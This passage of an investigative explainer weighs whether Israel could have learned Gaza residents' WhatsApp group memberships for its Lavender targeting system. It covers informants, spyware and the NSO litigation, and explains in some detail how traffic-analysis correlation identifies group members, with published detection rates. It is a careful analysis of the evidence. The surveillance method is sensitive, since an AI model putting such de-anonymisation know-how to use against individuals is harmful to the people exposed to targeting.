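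Lists collected this way would have gaps. A person could appear to have no ties to militants only because the army had not accessed the right phone.

### Informants, captured phones and spyware

In comments reported by Common Dreams in May 2024, the journalist Marc Owen Jones said Israel could get WhatsApp data without Meta, through informants, captured devices or spyware. The article gives no evidence that Israel had used any of these to collect lists of group members.

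An informant could pass on the member lists of his own groups and report who joined or left. He might also get into other groups if their members trusted him. There is some indirect evidence that Israel had the means to recruit informants. According to Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025), the Israeli military used recordings of Palestinians' phone calls to blackmail individuals. The article does not say that the military blackmailed people into becoming informants or asked anyone about WhatsApp.

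A captured phone, once unlocked, would show every group its owner was in, along with the messages. It would probably stop showing changes to those groups once the owner's contacts heard of his capture and removed him. Israeli ground forces entered Gaza in late October 2023, but Abraham's sources said that the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Phones that troops seized in Gaza would therefore have come too late for the first lists, but attackers whom Israel killed or captured on its own territory on 7 October may have been carrying phones. None of the officers in the +972 report described the army taking group lists from captured phones.

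Spyware would give Israel the most information. Once it controls a phone, an operator can see what the owner sees, including the current members of every group the owner is in and messages that WhatsApp has decrypted, so end-to-end encryption offers no protection.

The best-documented case of spyware on WhatsApp is the attack that led the company to sue NSO Group in 2019. NSO used its Pegasus spyware, which can infect a phone without the owner tapping anything. The targets included human rights activists, journalists and diplomats, according to Muncaster (2026), in *WhatsApp Discovers NSO Group-Linked Spearphishing Attempts*. The attack reached about 1,400 phones, seven times the 200 in the example above, so spyware could in principle operate on the necessary scale.

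In 2025, a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages. A judge found the sum excessive and cut it to $4 million, but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). On 8 June 2026, Meta asked the court to hold NSO in contempt for violating that order. Meta's *Fighting Spyware* (2026) describes attempts to trick people into clicking malicious links, as well as test accounts and groups that the company attributed to NSO. One of the three malicious domains on Meta's list is "ghazacast", apparently named after Gaza. It might have been bait for people who follow news from there, but the name doesn't identify the targets or who was spying on them.

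Judge Phyllis Hamilton denied the motion on 16 October 2026. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, reports that WhatsApp relied entirely on a declaration by one Meta security engineer, who found 23 new accounts with characteristics that Meta associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp withheld details of how he found them because it feared they would help spyware companies avoid detection. Hamilton ruled that WhatsApp had not provided enough "clear and convincing evidence".

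Nothing in the litigation links NSO to Lavender. WhatsApp also would not necessarily know about every infection that exposed its users' groups. Meta notes that NSO's chief executive confirmed in court that NSO also looks for ways into phones that do not involve WhatsApp. An operator who broke into a phone through a web browser could still open the victim's WhatsApp groups.

### WhatsApp's internal assessment

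Israel could also have looked for group members without getting into anyone's phone. In an internal assessment from March 2024, WhatsApp's security team warned colleagues that government agencies were "bypassing our encryption" to work out who messages whom, who belongs to private groups, and perhaps where users are. The Intercept reported on the assessment that May. The team was describing traffic analysis, which means inferring who communicates with whom from the timing and size of encrypted data, without reading it.

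An agency that monitors a network can easily tell when someone is using WhatsApp, because the data passes through servers identifiable as Meta's. It can also see the user's IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. The internet or phone company can match that number to a customer's account.

The engineers then described ways to connect users with each other. One relies on group messages sending a burst of data of the same size to every member's device. Another measures the delay between when a message is sent and when it is received, which may be enough to estimate how far away the recipient is. They considered calls the hardest connections to hide.

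WhatsApp's own specialists urged the company to act against the "ongoing exploitation" of these weaknesses. But they did not describe a specific operation in which they knew a state had used them, and they reported no use by Israel. They cited reporting by the New York Times and Amnesty International about governments that had used the same techniques to monitor dissidents' use of encrypted apps. The assessment is good evidence that the specialists thought a government could identify group members, but much weaker evidence that any particular government had done so.

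### How an observer could find a group's members

When someone posts a photo in a group, members who are online receive bursts of data of the same size at almost the same moment. Encryption doesn't hide roughly how large those bursts are.

A single burst of traffic on one phone would reveal little, since it could have come from any chat. But someone watching a whole network could note when a burst reached a known militant's phone and how large it was, then look for other phones that received a similar burst at that time. Many would match once by coincidence, but fewer would keep matching over later bursts.

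Suppose that the network has a million phones and that 1% of the phones outside the group match each burst by chance (invented numbers). After one message, about 10,000 unrelated phones are still candidates. After two there are about 100, and after three only one:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

This calculation assumes that chance matches are independent, meaning that a phone that matched the first burst by chance is no more likely than any other to match the second. That would not be true of real phones, because some people use WhatsApp far more than others and many groups would be busy at once after an airstrike. People might also forward the same video to several groups within seconds. The observer would then need more messages to rule out the unrelated phones.

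The computer scientists Bahramali, Houmansadr and colleagues tested the principle on real apps in *Practical Traffic Analysis Attacks on Secure Messaging Applications* (2020). They assumed that the observer could intercept users' encrypted traffic but had no help from the messaging company. The observer also needed a record of the group's activity, which he could get by joining the group or by monitoring the traffic of one member he had already identified. An army that knew some militants' phones could use the second method.

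The researchers wrote two detection programs. The first counts how many of the group's messages fall within three seconds of a similarly sized burst in a user's traffic. The second, which is slower but more accurate, compares the overall pattern of the group's messages with that of the user's traffic. They tested both on 500 Telegram channels. With 15 minutes of traffic, the second program detected 94% of the true links between users and channels and wrongly linked about one unrelated user in 1,000. With an hour of traffic, it wrongly linked about one in 20,000.

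WhatsApp had no public channels to join, so the researchers set up a private group and sent messages in the pattern of randomly chosen Telegram channels. The results were comparable to those for Telegram. The test was artificial, because the researchers controlled the group and ran the app on virtual machines instead of phones. Nearly half of the messages in their Telegram data were photos, which produce larger and more distinctive bursts of traffic than short texts do. A family chat of mostly one-line messages would probably be harder to detect.

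Even these error rates would produce many false matches in a large population. If a group had 50 members on a network of a million phones, the second program would find about 47 of them after 15 minutes, but it would also flag about 1,000 people outside the group, so fewer than 5% of those flagged would be members. If it still detected 94% of members after an hour, it would flag about 50 unrelated people, and roughly half of those flagged would be members. The same base-rate problem affects Lavender's ratings. An agency could reduce the errors by watching for days instead of an hour, since each new message gives it another chance to rule out unrelated phones.

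The comparisons would take little computing time. Bahramali and colleagues measured about two microseconds per comparison for the first program and 167 for the second. At those speeds, comparing one group with a million phones would take about two seconds with the first program and just under three minutes with the second. Collecting clean traffic from all those phones would be much harder.

### Would it work in Gaza?

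According to WhatsApp's engineers, the matching requires all members of a group to be on the same network and within the same country or "treaty jurisdiction". The Intercept suggested that this term might refer to countries that share intelligence. An agency can't compare phones whose traffic it doesn't see, so members abroad would be missing from its list, though it might still find those at home.

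Gaza comes close to meeting the requirement. Palestinian companies run its telecommunications, but its internet traffic ultimately passes through Israeli fiber-optic cables, which Israel can monitor. This gives Israel better access than most governments would have in a foreign territory. But this access does not show that Israel recorded the traffic or searched it for WhatsApp groups.

The war would also have made matching harder. In tests by Bahramali and colleagues, a member's traffic matched 92% of the group's messages on a connection of one megabit per second, but only 82% at a tenth of that speed. An observer who required three matches out of three would miss about 22% of members on the faster connection and 44% on the slower one. A phone that had lost its connection would get its messages later, possibly all at once. A photograph published by Common Dreams shows Palestinians gathering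 at a stadium in Gaza City in January 2024 to get online. If many people share one connection, a burst is harder to attribute to a particular person.

Users can partly protect themselves by sending traffic through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes it through another computer, and mixing it with ordinary web browsing. This reduced the researchers' detection rate from 93% to 70%. WhatsApp's engineers considered helping by delaying messages or sending decoy data, but delays would make the app feel slower for everyone, and decoys would drain batteries and increase phone bills. They also suggested a special security mode for people at risk. Matthew Green, a professor of cryptography at Johns Hopkins University, warned that people in Gaza who turned it on might "stand out like a sore thumb", which could attract the army's attention.

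Green also said the accuracy of such correlations "can be very good or even just good" but can also be middling. He said a system that used them to choose targets would kill innocent people without anyone knowing why. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who heads Amnesty International's Security Lab, said researchers had long known the attacks were technically possible, but it was an open question whether they would be practical or reliable across a whole country. The tests, which covered a few hundred channels, do not show whether the attacks would work at that scale.

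### What Meta's employees feared and what Meta replied

Four Meta employees told The Intercept that WhatsApp staff had speculated that Israel might be using traffic analysis to monitor Palestinians. Most of the staff who knew about the engineers' assessment had discovered it only after the +972 report and the articles that followed it. They were combining the report's WhatsApp detail with the engineers' warning. Their concern was reasonable, but it doesn't add a new source on Lavender, and none of the four employees is reported to have seen Israel collect anything. The four also said that their efforts to get Meta to disclose what it knew had failed.

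The company's spokesperson, Christina LoNigro, said the assessment was "not a reflection of a vulnerability in WhatsApp". She called the risk theoretical and said it was not unique to WhatsApp. She did not answer when the outlet asked if the company had investigated whether Israel was exploiting it.

LoNigro was right that other apps have the same weakness, a point also made in the assessment. The 2020 tests worked on Signal and Telegram too. "Theoretical" fairly describes the evidence about Israel, but researchers had made the technique itself work on WhatsApp four years earlier. The word also fits poorly with the engineers' phrase "ongoing exploitation".

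LoNigro also said that the company had "no evidence of vulnerabilities in how WhatsApp works". This is weak evidence against surveillance in Gaza, because the engineers had written that the inspection of network traffic is "completely invisible to us". An observer who only copies data from a cable leaves no trace on Meta's servers, so an internal investigation might have found nothing even if Israel was monitoring traffic this way. Meta could still have told its users whether it had investigated.

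More recent research gives another reason not to infer much from what WhatsApp has noticed. In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) used the feature that shows users which of their contacts have the app. From a single university server, with five accounts, they checked more than 100 million phone numbers an hour and eventually found 3.5 billion WhatsApp accounts. They did not try to hide, and WhatsApp did not stop them, though it has since fixed the problem. They could collect profile pictures, short profile texts and public encryption keys, but this method would not have given Israel group membership, the sign in Y.S.'s book.

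Traffic analysis remains possible. Gegenhuber and colleagues write that common designs for encrypted messaging still let someone who observes message patterns map users' social connections. *Conformal Prediction for Offensive Security* (2026) uses a messaging app to illustrate how someone who sees only the volume and timing of messages might guess a user's closest friends. Neither paper examines Israeli surveillance.

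### Later reporting on Israel's collection of phone data

Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, report that Yossi Sariel, the Unit 8200 commander who wrote the 2021 book, met Microsoft's chief executive in late 2021 and won support for a plan to give the unit its own area on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The unit then built a system to store recordings of millions of mobile phone calls that Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank made each day. According to Arab News, the unit reportedly used the calls to identify bombing targets in Gaza.

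In September 2025 Microsoft cut off the unit's access to the technology behind the system, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* (2025). The case shows that Sariel's unit collected data about Palestinians on an enormous scale, but the data were phone calls, not WhatsApp groups. A unit with records of who called whom might also have had less use for group lists, because it could already see many of the same relationships.

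Unit 8200 intercepted the calls itself and stored them on Microsoft's servers. Meta is accused of handing over information about its own users, so Microsoft's role is not a precedent for that accusation.

WhatsApp comes up in reporting on another project. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* describes how the army was training a language model on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations. The Jerusalem Post's account of the investigation quotes a source explaining that the developers could not find enough spoken Arabic online because the internet has no transcripts "of calls or WhatsApp conversations" in the quantity needed. He did not say that the unit had intercepted WhatsApp messages or mention group membership.

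The newspaper also repeated the Guardian's allegation that Unit 8200 had mobilized officers from Google, Meta and Microsoft to work on the model. This shows that people moved between Meta and the unit, as Biggar had suspected. But the unit reportedly chose them for their expertise in language models, and nobody has reported that they brought WhatsApp data with them.

Abraham discussed Lavender again in an interview for +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, recorded after Microsoft cut off the unit. He described the ratings and the threshold but did not name WhatsApp groups as an input. He explained that finding information in an earlier publication can force Israel's military censor to let him report it. That makes it somewhat more plausible that he quoted Y.S.'s book to get a real feature of Lavender past the censor, though he did not say he had done so.

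The most detailed recent description of the data comes from reporting on Lebanon. Bulos's *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* describes Israel's killing in February 2026 of Ahmad Turmus, a 62-year-old liaison between Hezbollah and the residents of his village. An AI specialist who had worked with defense firms told the Los Angeles Times that Israel's system draws on "phone metadata, location pings, SIM card swaps, app usage, social media behavior" and sometimes banking data or facial recognition. He added that drones could carry devices that imitate cell towers so that phones connect to them.

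Frequent SIM changes resemble one of the signs in Y.S.'s book, and the system also maps people's relationships. But the article never mentions WhatsApp. "App usage" could mean only which apps a person opens and when, which would reveal much less than a list of the people in his groups. The specialist spoke anonymously about a system in another country, years after the first Lavender lists.

He said that much of the data came from commercial platforms, mobile networks, partner intelligence agencies or "spies on the ground", and that a lot of it was "scraped", which does not require a company's consent. So even if Israel had WhatsApp group lists, that would not show that Meta supplied them.
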